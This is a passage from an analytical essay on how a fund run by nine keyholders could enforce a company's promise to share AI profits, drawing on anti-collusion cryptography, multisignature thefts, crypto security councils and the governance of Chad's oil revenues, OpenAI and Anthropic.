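*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme meant to deter a full quorum from colluding. If any group reconstructs the secret without permission, at least one of its members obtains proof that it did. That member can take the proof to a judge, which might be a blockchain program that keeps a deposit from every holder and confiscates the deposits of the guilty.

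A simple version would attach the dealer's signature to each share, so that anyone holding another member's signed share could show that its owner had given it away. But the colluders could remove the signatures before swapping shares, or run a joint computation that revealed the secret without revealing their shares to each other. Dziembowski and colleagues block this by making reconstruction depend on a very large number of hash calculations, which one machine can do quickly. They assume that several machines computing jointly on hidden inputs cannot. The colluders therefore have to do the work on one machine, and whoever runs it gets evidence against the others. The scheme also prevents the dealer and all the other holders from framing an honest holder.

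The snitching scheme suits secrets that should stay hidden until a set date, such as bids in an auction. It could protect the key to the enforcer's encrypted weights if the judge knew which reconstructions the fund had authorised. It is a poor fit for the signing key because it depends on making joint computation impractical, while FROST lets six holders sign jointly without reconstructing the key.

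It also fails if one party controls enough shares, as a government would if it seized six keys, because that party has nobody to betray it. Dziembowski and colleagues exclude this case from the start. The abstract of follow-up work published by the IACR (2025), an international association of cryptographers, limits the guarantee to settings without a large coalition of parties that trust one another. Six old friends might form such a coalition.

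*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding the first holder to prove knowledge of the secret and fining all the others. The scheme makes no assumption about how the colluders communicate. Only one holder can win the reward, so if at least two members of every possible quorum care about money, the slower one has reason not to join. In the fund, this would work with up to four keyholders who wanted to do harm regardless of the money.

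With five such keyholders, a sixth could join them, report the collusion first and collect the reward. The rule would then also fine the three keyholders who had taken no part. The judge can't tell them from the guilty, because under a plain threshold any six keyholders could have been responsible.

Gong and colleagues solve this by restricting which groups may act. In one of their examples, seven holders form only seven permitted groups of three, and any two holders share exactly one group. If two holders report, the judge can therefore identify the third. This approach would suit the fund badly. The fund could permit at most 12 of the 84 possible groups of six if any five keyholders were to share at most one permitted group. Even with all 12 permitted, most sets of three absent keyholders would block every change, whereas blocking takes four absences under the plain rule. The deterrent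 would also fail if even one keyholder was willing to do harm regardless of the penalty.

### When the coalition punishes informers

Rewards for informers work less well if the colluders can prepare for them. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies "smart collusion", in which the colluders first lock deposits into a contract of their own. The contract destroys the deposit of any member who informs, and it can destroy everyone's deposits if the report is anonymous.

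The colluders have the advantage of moving last, because the fund must publish its penalties and rewards before they write their contract. Kelkar and colleagues prove that no system of rewards and fines can withstand retaliation deposits of unlimited size, even if reports are anonymous and identify every colluder. But they give a system that resists deposits up to roughly *k* − 1 times as large as its own, and show that no system can do much better.

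The multiple for the fund is about five, so if each keyholder deposited $10 million, a coalition could silence its members by having each lock up a little over $50 million. That is only 3% of the $1.7 billion each member would get from dividing one year's payment. To resist retaliation deposits of $1.7 billion, the fund would need about $340 million from each keyholder, which would exclude most trade unions and nearly every judge.

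Kelkar and colleagues are more hopeful about services that continue indefinitely. Suppose the fund's keyholders secretly sell signatures to the company, and any of them can report it at any later time. The retaliation contract would have to hold the company's deposit forever, because the threat would end when the deposit was returned. Locking up the deposit permanently makes collusion less attractive where the gains are modest. A company that saved billions every year might accept that cost, but the fund should still never set a deadline for reporting.

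### Who can punish a quorum

All of these schemes produce evidence, which deters keyholders only if someone outside the coalition can punish them. If six keyholders openly sign a cut from a tenth to a hundredth, there is nothing left to detect. They will keep the money unless a court, an employer or a deposit contract can penalize them.

The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the expected gain. Suppose a keyholder expects to gain $1.7 billion and has a 50% chance of being caught, in which case the gain is lost as well. A purely financial penalty would have to exceed $1.7 billion to make the attempt unprofitable on average. If the chance of being caught were 10%, it would have to exceed $15 billion. The threat of prison, or the power to reverse the change, is a more realistic deterrent than a deposit of that size.

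If the same six signatures needed to alter the enforcer are enough to alter the deposit contract, the coalition can return its own money before it acts. The deposits therefore need a separate custodian whose members do not sit on the fund's board.

Coercion by a government is harder to punish, because the government may control the courts that would hear the case. It can pardon the keyholders, repay their deposits or prosecute the one who informed. A foreign court could still fine the keyholders, but only if they had money there or a reason to visit. Even a successful prosecution may not recover what the public lost, unless a delay has kept the change from taking effect.

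## What has happened to systems guarded by several keys

Several organisations already protect large sums with rules much like the fund's six-of-nine rule, and some have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Most of them run cryptocurrency services, where a payment goes through as soon as it has enough valid signatures, and no bank can reverse it.

### Keys under one roof

The closest match to the fund's rule is Ronin, a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its video game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, a program that holds deposits on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. The bridge had nine keyholders, called validators, and released money when any five signed. In March 2022, thieves gained control of five keys and took 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million digital dollars. Trend Micro's *Hacker Steals Over $600M in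 Crypto From Axie Infinity’s Ronin Network* (2022) valued the loss at about $625 million.

The thieves obtained all five signatures they needed by breaking into one company, Sky Mavis. Ronin's *Back to Building*, a review of the theft, explains that Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, Axie DAO allowed the company to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later, intruders deceived a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and found four keys and a way to obtain the fifth signature.

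Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It discovered the theft six days later, when a user tried to take out 5,000 ether and couldn't.

According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the threshold had been only five so that payments could continue without the validators that kept falling behind or getting stuck. Within days of the discovery, Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis would require eight signatures. That made theft harder, but any two stalled validators could now stop every withdrawal, and Sky Mavis could do so alone. The company soon had 11 validators and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. It promised to repay users from its own funds and a $150 million investment round.

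Ronin named its small number of validators as the root cause. This is only partly convincing, because nine separate organisations with no standing permission to sign for one another would have been much harder to rob. Adding validators helps if other people run them. In the fund, a trade union that let the company sign for it during a busy month could create the same weakness, and the list of nine keyholders would not show it.

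Multichain, another bridge operator, used threshold signing, so no single machine was supposed to hold a whole key. In July 2023, more than $125 million left its accounts. A week later, the company announced that Chinese police had detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, in May and had confiscated his computers, phones and hardware wallets. It also said that the machines holding the key shares ran under his personal cloud account and that the other operators had lost access to them. Multichain then shut down, and it has never become publicly clear who moved the money.

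If Multichain's account is right, splitting the key gave almost no protection, because one person could reach all the pieces. Customers could not tell, because a threshold signature does not show how many people made it. A multisignature would have shown separate keys, but not who paid for the computers. The fund's keyholders would need to run their own equipment, even if the company offered to host it for free.

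### Signers who approved something else

In February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in ether in a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea. The ether was in a wallet that required several signatures. Intruders had tampered with the web page that Safe, the wallet's supplier, provided for preparing transactions, so three authorised signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets. The transaction they approved with their own keys actually gave the intruders control of the wallet.

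The signers also had separate hardware devices, but these did not display the transaction in a form people could easily check. More signatures would probably not have helped, because every additional signer would have looked at the same page. Benaloh and colleagues worried about the same weakness in elections, where trustees usually run identical software from one supplier. Within days, Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to cover the loss. Safe rebuilt its systems and replaced its credentials.

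Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes how thieves robbed Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. The thieves posed as a trading company, met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to gain trust. They then got members of Drift's security council to sign transactions in advance without understanding what these would allow. On 1 April 2026, they used the signatures to take over the exchange's administration and removed about $285 million in twelve minutes.

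Those signatures were especially dangerous because Drift's signed transactions did not expire, so the thieves could keep them until they were ready, and because administrative changes took effect immediately. The five-minute limit in Fernandez's software would have solved the first problem. The fund could use a limit of a few weeks, which would give nine people time to consider a proposal without leaving signed approvals valid for years.

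Checking is harder for the fund than it was for either exchange. A careful Bybit signer with better equipment could have seen that the transaction was not a transfer, but the fund's keyholders cannot tell from a matching fingerprint how new weights will behave.

### Voting with customers' tokens

Steem, a blockchain for blogging, had elected operators, called witnesses, instead of a small set of permanent keyholders. Users elected 20 witnesses, who ran the network with a rotating twenty-first, and changing the basic rules required agreement from 17 of the 21. Each user's vote counted in proportion to the tokens they had locked up. Because users could back as many as 30 candidates with full weight, the largest bloc of tokens could choose all 20 elected witnesses.

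Steemit, the company that launched the network, owned about a fifth of the tokens. The witnesses understood that it had promised to spend them on developing Steem and not to vote with them. In February 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit. The witnesses feared that he would not feel bound by the promise, so they changed the software to freeze the company's tokens.

On 2 March, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex locked up their customers' deposited tokens and voted for a new set of witnesses, who replaced all 20 incumbents. The new witnesses lifted the freeze, which allowed Steemit to vote with its tokens as well. Binance's chief executive said the exchange had thought it was supporting a routine upgrade. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after users protested.

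Many of the opponents left and, on 20 March, started a new blockchain, Hive, which copied most users' balances but left out those of Steemit and some accounts that had backed the replacement witnesses. In May, Steem's witnesses approved a change that took about 23.6 million tokens, then worth around $5 million, from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to opponents of the takeover.

Of these cases, Steem comes nearest to reneging. A new owner inherited a promise made by the old one, and the people who wanted to enforce it lost control of the software through an election that followed the rules. The decisive votes came from tokens that exchanges held in custody but did not own, which the voting system counted like any others. Similarly, if shareholders elected the public's representatives on the fund's board, banks and investment managers might cast most of the votes on behalf of people who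 had never heard of the election.

The witnesses' freeze was also an aggressive use of a quorum, because it locked up legally bought property over something its owner might do. Steem's losing side could leave with a copy of the ledger, but people who depend on the fund could copy only the enforcer, not the company's profits.

### The election that nobody could count

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election to fill seven posts and encrypted the votes so that the result could be read only with the help of three trustees. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association required all three so that no two of them could collude to learn individual votes or decide the outcome. One trustee then irretrievably lost a key, and the votes could not be counted, although nobody had stolen anything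 or tampered with the votes.

The association ran the election again. It lowered the threshold to two of three and, according to heise online's *WTF*, adopted a written procedure for handling the keys. The trustee who had lost the key resigned, and Turner reports that the association appointed a replacement for the new vote.

A reader of Schneier's blog asked whether the new rule defeated the purpose of the old one, since any two trustees can now collude. It does defeat it, at least partly. With the one-in-ten odds used earlier for the fund, moving from three of three to two of three cuts the chance of a lockout from 27% to 2.8%, but raises the chance of a corrupt quorum from 0.1% to 2.8%. This is probably a sensible trade for an association whose members know one another. Requiring three of five trustees would make both a lockout and a corrupt quorum less likely than under two of three,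 if the association could find five people willing to look after a key.

The mistake was also easy to correct, because the members could vote again. If the fund encrypted the only copy of its enforcer and then lost too many keys, it could not recover by repeating a process. It would need a tested backup, and anyone who could restore that backup would also be a keyholder.

### Ceremonies for the internet's root key

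The longest-running and least dramatic example is the root key of the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The key sits at the top of the system and lets computers check that the answers are genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, has held public ceremonies for using the key since 2010, normally four times a year. At each one, participants use it to sign the working keys that will protect the top of the system for the next three months.

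ICANN keeps copies of the root key in signing devices at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Each site has seven volunteers, and at least three must take part for the device to work. Seven more volunteers hold parts of a key that protects the backups, and restoring a backup takes five of them. The volunteers come from many countries and do not work for ICANN. Everyone at the signing ceremonies follows a published script, and ICANN streams the ceremonies and keeps the recordings online.

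The volunteers have less physical control than one might expect from these numbers. A volunteer at one of the two sites keeps a metal key at home. It opens a deposit box in ICANN's building, which contains the smartcards that activate the signing device. ICANN also has the safes and the devices. In February 2020, a safe failed to open and a locksmith drilled into it, which delayed the ceremony by several days. Two months later, the pandemic kept most volunteers from travelling, so some sent their box keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony by video. The staff signed enough working keys to last nine months in case the next ceremonies could not take place.

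Both episodes are reassuring about continuity, because the system kept running. They are less reassuring about the volunteers' ability to restrain ICANN, since a determined organisation could drill the deposit boxes as well. The main obstacle to misuse is that it would be hard to hide. Many people would have to depart from a public script in a recorded room, and network operators around the world could respond by refusing to trust the key. The fund could copy the script and the recording at little cost, but it would have no equivalent of the operators, because the public has no comparable way to refuse a payment that is too small.

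ICANN's experience also shows that replacing a widely used key can take years. It planned its first replacement for October 2017 but postponed it by a year after finding signs that many machines were not ready to trust the new key. For the second, a routine replacement, it created a key in April 2024, started publishing it in January 2025 and scheduled the switch for 11 October 2026, two and a half years after creating the key. A fund with a handful of machines could move much faster, but one that had put its public key into thousands of chips might not be able to.

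### Standards for emergency councils

Many networks built on Ethereum have a security council, a group that can replace the network's software quickly when someone finds a flaw. These councils are the nearest existing equivalent to a board that can rewrite an AI enforcer. Base follows the public standard in L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, which requires a council to have at least eight members and at least 75% of them to approve a change. Members should also come from different companies and jurisdictions where possible, and the council must publish their names or pseudonyms.

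The fund's six of nine would fail, because six is only 67% of nine. Seven of nine would pass.

L2BEAT also treats keys that belong to the same organisation as one, and counts the fewest organisations that could reach the threshold together. By this count, Ronin's five-of-nine threshold required only two organisations, because Sky Mavis needed just one other validator. The forgotten permission reduced that number to one, but a list of key owners would not have shown the permission.

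The standard also requires that outsiders hold enough seats to block a decision, which Bankless puts at no less than 26%. In a council of eight, that means three members. If all three refuse, the remaining five fall short of the six needed to act. When Bankless wrote, only eight of the 136 projects that L2BEAT reviewed for its new classification in 2025 had qualified for Stage 1, the lowest level that requires a proper council.

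Counting outside keyholders is easier than establishing that they are independent. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a forum post about the council of one large network, warns that identity checks confirm who members are but cannot rule out that they are acting for someone else. Councils also share members. According to the Arbitrum Foundation, the firm Gauntlet sits on the councils of Arbitrum, Scroll and Polygon. This overlap may simply reflect a shortage of qualified people, but it means that pressure on one firm could affect three networks. A fund looking for nine keyholders who understand AI systems might face a similar shortage.

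Some councils have much narrower powers. In 2026, ENS, which provides readable names for Ethereum addresses, asked its token holders to elect an eight-member council that could only cancel approved changes before they took effect (ENS, 2026). Five members would be enough to act, and ENS could remove members who exceeded their mandate. The lower threshold makes sense because five bad members could at most block approved changes.

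Holding a key also doesn't give a council the means to do its job. On Starknet, three of the 12 council members can in principle restart the network if its usual operator stops. L2BEAT doubts that they could do this in time, because it takes specialised machinery and a lot of coordination. It has proposed requiring networks to remain safe even if the council permanently disappears. One respondent objected that this requirement belongs at a later stage of development, since younger networks can reasonably rely on an honest council to rescue them. For the fund, the question would be whether six keyholders could run the enforcer without the company's engineers.

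### What Arbitrum's council has done with its power

Arbitrum has a 12-member council, any nine of whom can change the network's core software without delay. Most of its work is maintenance. Arbitrum Foundation's October 2025 notice, *Security Council Emergency Action*, describes an emergency repair that the council completed about two hours after hearing of the problem. Another repair, described in the foundation's May 2026 notice, took 66 hours. Somebody had found a way for any user to cut the link that carries token holders' decisions to the main software, which would have left their votes without effect. Preparing the repair took nearly all of that time, and nine members reviewed and signed the finished version within 40 minutes.

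A month earlier, the council had used the same power to take money out of someone else's account. On 18 April 2026, thieves stole tokens worth about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service for investing ether. Kelp's bridge had relied on a single verifier, so its threshold was effectively one. About 30,766 ether from the theft, worth $71 million, ended up at an Arbitrum address to which only the thieves had the private key.

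The council got around this by changing the software. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the program that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a transaction in another user's name, sent the ether to an address that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could unlock, and restored the original program, all in one step. Nine people were enough to do this, whereas reversing a theft on Ethereum in 2016 required much of the network to adopt new software.

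A council member quoted by Travers Smith said that the council had debated the ethics and politics of the decision at length and had heard from law enforcement. Most replies to the foundation's notice were grateful. Several also pointed out that Arbitrum had published no criteria for using the mechanism and that nothing in it limited its use to thieves, so the same nine people could have taken any user's money.

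Arbitrum's council used this power again six months later. The FBI says that North Korea stole more than $6 billion from Binance on or about 29 October 2026 (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The next day, the council moved 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of the network's own tokens from an address linked to the theft, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) put the value at $30 million and the number of approvals at nine. By December, a token-holder vote on giving the money to Binance had reached quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

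There is a good case for both seizures, and in both the council left the final decision to a larger group. But before April, many users probably believed that only the holder of a private key could move money from an Arbitrum address. Similarly, the rules of an AI enforcer governed by nine keyholders might look permanent for years, until six of the keyholders found a good enough reason to set them aside.

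### A court joins the quorum

Releasing the Kelp ether proved harder than freezing it. Arbitrum's token holders voted 90.96% in favour of releasing it to a fund for the victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). By the time the result came in, people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea had claimed the ether, and their lawyers had served a restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO, the body in which the token holders vote.

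On 8 May, a federal judge in Manhattan allowed the token holders to vote on sending the ether to Aave LLC, an American company connected to one of the affected lending services. yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* notes that the restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer. Under the amended proposal (Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*), Aave could hold the ether but not spend it until the court decided who was entitled to it.

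The original plan was to put the ether in a wallet with four keyholders from different organisations, three of whom would have to approve any payment. The amended proposal replaced this with a wallet controlled by Aave alone, partly for convenience and partly to comply with the order. A dispute over ownership had moved custody from several organisations to one company that the court could hold responsible.

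Courts can also compel a custodian to act. After thieves took about $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in 2022, the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis, a lending application, to use a weakness in its own software to recover some of the assets. Travers Smith expects courts may make similar orders against people who help run a network. The fund's keyholders could receive such orders too, and a judge might side with the company's creditors rather than the public.

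### From stolen money to a broken promise

In nearly all of these cases, someone could eventually count what was missing. Even so, Ronin took six days to notice a gap of $625 million, and only did so because a withdrawal failed. If six keyholders approved a version of the enforcer that understated profits by a fifth, every payment would still arrive on time, and nobody could find the shortfall without knowing what the old version would have paid. The fund should therefore keep copies of earlier versions with people outside the quorum, who could run them on the same accounts and compare the results.

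Because the losses could be counted, they could also be repaid. Sky Mavis promised to reimburse its users, and Bybit covered its customers' losses. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that Binance said it had replaced everything stolen. These companies wanted to keep their customers, which gave them good reason to raise thresholds and tighten procedures afterwards. A company that had arranged the underpayment itself would have no such reason. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how a company behaves when keeping its promise is against its interests. The main exception is Steem, where the holders of the larger bloc of tokens won.

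These cases also cannot establish how often shared custody fails. Journalists report large thefts, but not a company that has required two signatures on every payment for ten years without incident. Some failures are missing too, because a board that lawfully votes to weaken its own commitments would not appear on any list of hacks.

The cases are useful mainly for showing where the separation between keyholders breaks down. At Ronin and Bybit, the thieves exploited something that several keyholders shared, such as an employer's network or a supplier's web page, so they did not have to corrupt the required number of keyholders one by one. None of the thieves in these cases had to break the mathematics of signatures. Founders of a fund who wanted to learn from this would spend more time finding out who supplies the keyholders' devices, hosts their machines and has permission to sign for them,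 and less time choosing between six and seven signatures.

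## How multi-stakeholder boards hold or lose control

In practice, the fund's nine keyholders would form a board, with meetings, a budget, a charter and some way of replacing members. A multi-stakeholder board gives its seats to groups with different interests, such as a company, its workers and the public. The keys determine whether the machines accept the board's decisions, but who holds those keys in the future depends on the charter and the law behind it.

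### What a board adds to the keys

A board can question and revise a proposal, whereas a signature only lets a keyholder approve or refuse it. If the company wants a new definition of profit, the board can ask why, hear an accountant who disagrees, and send back a narrower version. It can also hire someone to test new weights, which a keyholder who sees only their cryptographic fingerprint cannot do alone. Members have to give reasons to colleagues who may know more than they do, and the minutes record those reasons for the next board or for a judge.

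Directors usually also have legal duties to take reasonable care and to put the organisation's interests before their own. A court can make a director who sold a vote give back the money. But directors normally owe these duties to the organisation, not to everyone it affects. If the fund were a company wholly owned by the promiser, its directors might owe their loyalty to the promiser, and a member of the public who received too little might have no right to sue.

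### Who controls the members

A board's consent matters only if the party it is meant to restrain cannot choose the board's members. Suppose the company gains the right to fill vacancies in the fund. If three of the nine seats come up every year, the company will have a quorum of six after two years. If only one seat comes up each year, a quorum takes six years, though the company can block repairs after four. Requiring separate consent from each group doesn't help if the same party fills the seats in every group.

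Whoever has the power to dismiss members can change the board without waiting for their terms to end. A charter can allow dismissal only for misconduct, with a court deciding what counts, but then the board may be stuck for years with a keyholder who never answers messages.

A board can also lose control through its budget. If the company sets that budget, it can cut the payments to the accountants, so that members keep their votes but no longer know what they are voting on.

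The power to amend the charter can override all of these protections. The machines can require as many signatures to change the list of signers as to cut the public's share, but shareholders or a parliament may be able to rewrite the charter legally without using any keys. Even with a perfect charter, a board has little control if the organisation can carry on without it.

### Chad's oil revenues

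The closest precedent for a promise to share a windfall, backed by safeguards, comes from Chad. In the 1990s it was one of the poorest countries in the world, with oil in the south and no way to export it. A consortium led by Exxon planned a $4 billion pipeline project, approximately, to carry the oil through Cameroon to the Atlantic. The companies wanted the World Bank involved largely to protect them against political risk, which is the subject of Arbogast's *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation*. The Bank wanted a guarantee that the oil money would reach the poor.

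Chad's parliament approved a law to that effect on 30 December 1998, according to the World Bank's *Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development and Pipeline Project*, and the law came into force in January 1999. Of every $100 in royalties and dividends, $10 would go into savings for future generations, $72 to priority areas such as health, education and rural development, $4.50 to the oil-producing region, and $13.50 to the government's ordinary expenses.

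The consortium paid the royalties and dividends into a London account. Loan repayments and contributions to the savings fund came out of that account before the rest went to Chad, where an oversight college had to approve spending from the protected share. Four of the college's nine members came from civil society, including a trade union and religious groups. The other five came from the state, including parliament, the courts and the treasury.

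The arrangement had gaps from the start. Freezerbox's *Banking on Disaster* criticized it because taxes, customs duties and income from later oilfields would go directly to the government. The government also got around the rule before any oil reached the coast. In 2000 Chad received a signing bonus of about $25 million from two oil companies, which was neither a royalty nor a dividend, and spent several million of it on weapons. The International Monetary Fund then insisted on an audit, and the college later helped approve how the government used the money, according to *Bottom of the Barrel*.

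Outsiders also doubted that the monitors could enforce anything. The Bretton Woods Project's *Chad Cameroon oil and poverty reduction don't mix* (2003) counted seven levels of monitoring but found that only Exxon could track the project day to day. An international advisory group could make recommendations, but neither the World Bank nor Exxon had to follow them.

Oil began to flow in 2003, and prices rose far above forecasts. The Bretton Woods Project had reported an expected profit of $8 billion from the whole project, of which Chad would receive 22%, or about $1.8 billion. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Chad's resource curse*, the government had more than $2 billion to spend in 2008, almost 90% of it from oil, so that year's oil income roughly matched what Chad had expected over decades.

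In late 2005 the government, which faced rebels in the east and had fallen behind on salaries, proposed to rewrite the law. Parliament agreed on 29 December. The new version abolished the savings fund, added security to the list of priority areas and roughly doubled the share the government could spend freely. The government did not need the college's consent for these changes. The college's members could refuse payments that broke the law, but they could no longer refuse those that the new version had made legal.

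The World Bank responded in January 2006 by suspending its loans, which also froze the London account. Chad threatened to stop the oil unless it got its money, and in April rebels fought their way into the capital. The Bank lifted the suspension of its $300 million lending programme that month. On 14 July the two sides signed an agreement in which the government promised 70% of all its revenues to poverty programmes, as GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* reported. The agreement covered more types of income than the old law, but campaigners objected that it did not undo the earlier damage, including the loss of the savings fund and the treatment of arms spending as a priority.

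The second promise lasted two years. On 9 September 2008 the Bank ended the agreement because Chad had repeatedly failed to keep it (Rowell, 2008, *World Bank Pulls out of Chad Pipeline*). Chad had just repaid its outstanding loans for the project early, which came to about $66 million, or roughly 3% of what the government had available to spend that year.

| Party | Role on paper | Power in practice |
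|---|---|---|
| Oversight college | Approve spending from the protected share | Delay or refuse single payments, under whatever law was in force |
| Chad's government and parliament | Follow the 1999 law | Rewrite the law, and threaten to stop the oil |
| World Bank | Lend and monitor | Freeze the account and the loans, until Chad could afford to repay |
| Oil consortium | Pay into the London account | Hold back money at the source, at the risk of losing the oilfields |
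| Chad's public | Receive the benefits | Four seats on a college that the law could bypass |

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development and Pipeline Construction Program* concluded that arrangements designed for a limited amount of money "cracked" under a much larger one. That seems too generous, because higher revenue should have made it easier to save a tenth and still pay salaries. The revenue instead changed the bargaining position. Before construction, Chad had needed the Bank to get a pipeline at all. By 2006 the pipeline was built, and the Bank could threaten only to withhold loans that Chad needed less every month. This is Powell's commitment problem, since Chad grew stronger just as it had to keep its promises.

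The London account, which was out of Chad's reach, was the one safeguard that caused the government real difficulty. It gained only a few months and a second promise, because the oil itself remained in Chad.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

At OpenAI, staff and investors reversed a board decision without changing any rules. A nonprofit's board controlled the business, and its duty was to a mission of benefiting humanity. Investors had no board seats, and even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, could not appoint a director or veto a decision.

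On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave almost no details. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned the same day.

Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake. They had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and investors might have withdrawn if Altman had stayed away. On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

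The original vote was valid, and no court or shareholder overruled it. The directors could legally have refused every demand, but they would then have controlled a company with almost no staff. The fund's keyholders could end up in the same position if all the engineers who understood the enforcer worked for the company.

The board may still have been wrong to dismiss Altman. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. The staff may have saved the mission as well as their shares. A board's main advantage over a set of keys is that it can explain its decisions, and the directors made little use of it. A fuller explanation on the first day might have kept some employees on their side, though many had strong reasons to support Altman regardless.

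The nonprofit's legal position outlasted its directors. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for the nonprofit to give up control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had to be satisfied that the plan was proper. After talks with both offices, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed a different restructuring that October.

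OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and still controls the company through its right to appoint and dismiss all the directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. But when the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people who could dismiss the company's directors were mostly those directors themselves. OpenAI's staff can also still leave, as they could in 2023.

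The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control but not the cap on investors' returns, which the same restructuring removed. The cap mattered more than control for a promise to share wealth.

### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic put its safeguard above the board, in a separate trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and public policy, under arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of stock that generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public in November.

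According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust now elects four of the company's seven directors, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of that general vote, so a majority of them can fill all three seats. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit.

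The Trust is strong on appointment because neither the founders nor the investors pick the trustees. Its board majority is weaker, because it doesn't fully control one of its four seats. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's candidate for that seat, or its decision to dismiss a director who has not committed misconduct, and put the matter to a vote of employees. Without that seat, the Trust has chosen only three of the seven directors. Anthropic's employees therefore have a formal say over the seat that decides the majority, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to leave before anyone asked for their consent.

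A vacancy can have a similar effect. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post about the charter in force before the share sale, loops (2026) notes that one of the board seats the Trust fills was empty and that the chief executive could break a tied vote. If the three directors chosen by the Trust had disagreed with the other three, the chief executive, a founder, would have decided the vote. The Trust could have removed that possibility by filling the seat.

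How easily others can amend the Trust is less clear. The fullest public description, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), gives three routes. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, they could instead agree on one with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe in case the trustees behaved badly. The required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

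A failsafe that lets a supermajority of investors take power from bad trustees also lets them take it from good ones. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that outsiders cannot judge the Trust without knowing the thresholds, which Anthropic had not disclosed. These thresholds matter as much as the number of keyholders required in a six-of-nine key scheme. If a few large investors could reach the required supermajority together, the trustees would keep their power only while they didn't use it against those investors.

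By October 2026 the charter contained no way for stockholders to override the Trust. The trust agreement was not public, and loops inferred that it must contain the mechanism. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the later filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If that is right, insiders rather than outside investors are now best placed to set the Trust aside. The founders' special share also lets them veto anything put to a general vote. Even if such a vote required a two-thirds majority, they would need only a third of other shareholders' votes to win it. A change to the Trust might not go to a general vote, however.

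The founders lose their special share, and the power that comes with it, once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once the founders' share is gone, but thinks its members look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

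None of this was designed to protect Anthropic's promise to share its wealth. Lichtenberg reports that the company has now put the promised 5% of its shares into its Public Benefit Fund, in a share class without ordinary votes. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the S-1, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic's board decided the fund should give away less, the trustees' main recourse would be to replace directors, and they would have to care enough about the fund to do it.

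### Whether a board makes reneging harder

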